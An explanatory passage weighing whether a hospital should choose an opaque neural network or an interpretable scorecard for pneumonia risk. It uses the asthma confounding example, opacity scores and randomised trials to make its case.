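Whether this should worry the hospital depends on how it uses the predictions. If it only uses them to order extra checks for high-risk patients, people with asthma keep their usual treatment whatever the model predicts, so old records are a fairly good guide to how the model will perform. The hospital should run both models on its own patients for a while without acting on the results. If 200 patients become seriously ill during the test, the 95% margin of error on the difference of 7 percentage points is about 6 points, so the network is probably better. If the advantage persists, the hospital should rely on the validation data and choose the network, even if researchers can explain only 60% of its behaviour, because that figure wouldn't change the estimate of how many patients it is likely to miss.

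The choice is different if the hospital uses the predictions to send low-risk patients home. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients have asthma, and 5 of them would become seriously ill with intensive care but 20 would without it. If the network rates them all as low-risk, using it could lead to 15 more seriously ill patients, which outweighs the 7 extra cases it finds. The validation data wouldn't show this, because the patients with asthma in the old records all got intensive care. On the scorecard, doctors would see that asthma reduces the risk score, and they could correct the score.

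An opacity score should count in this second case, provided it measures something relevant. The hospital can test the network for the asthma problem by changing "asthma" from yes to no and checking whether the predicted risk rises, but such tests only work for problems someone has thought of. For other problems, it helps to know how much of the variation in the network's predictions comes from patterns that doctors have reviewed. If doctors have checked every effect in a simple summary of the network, a summary that reproduces 95% of the variation leaves less room for a hidden mistake than one that reproduces 60%, although the remaining 5% could all concern one small group of patients.

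With a figure of 60%, the hospital should use the scorecard or look for a better interpretable model. Caruana and colleagues found one that was about as accurate as less readable methods on pneumonia data from the 1990s research. If no such model is good enough, the hospital could run a randomised trial in which the network guides decisions for some patients and the scorecard for others, with doctors able to overrule both. Unlike old records, a trial shows what happens when people act on the predictions. If patients do better with the network in a large enough trial, that should outweigh its poor opacity score, just as doctors prescribe lithium because trials show that it works, even though its mechanism isn't fully understood.
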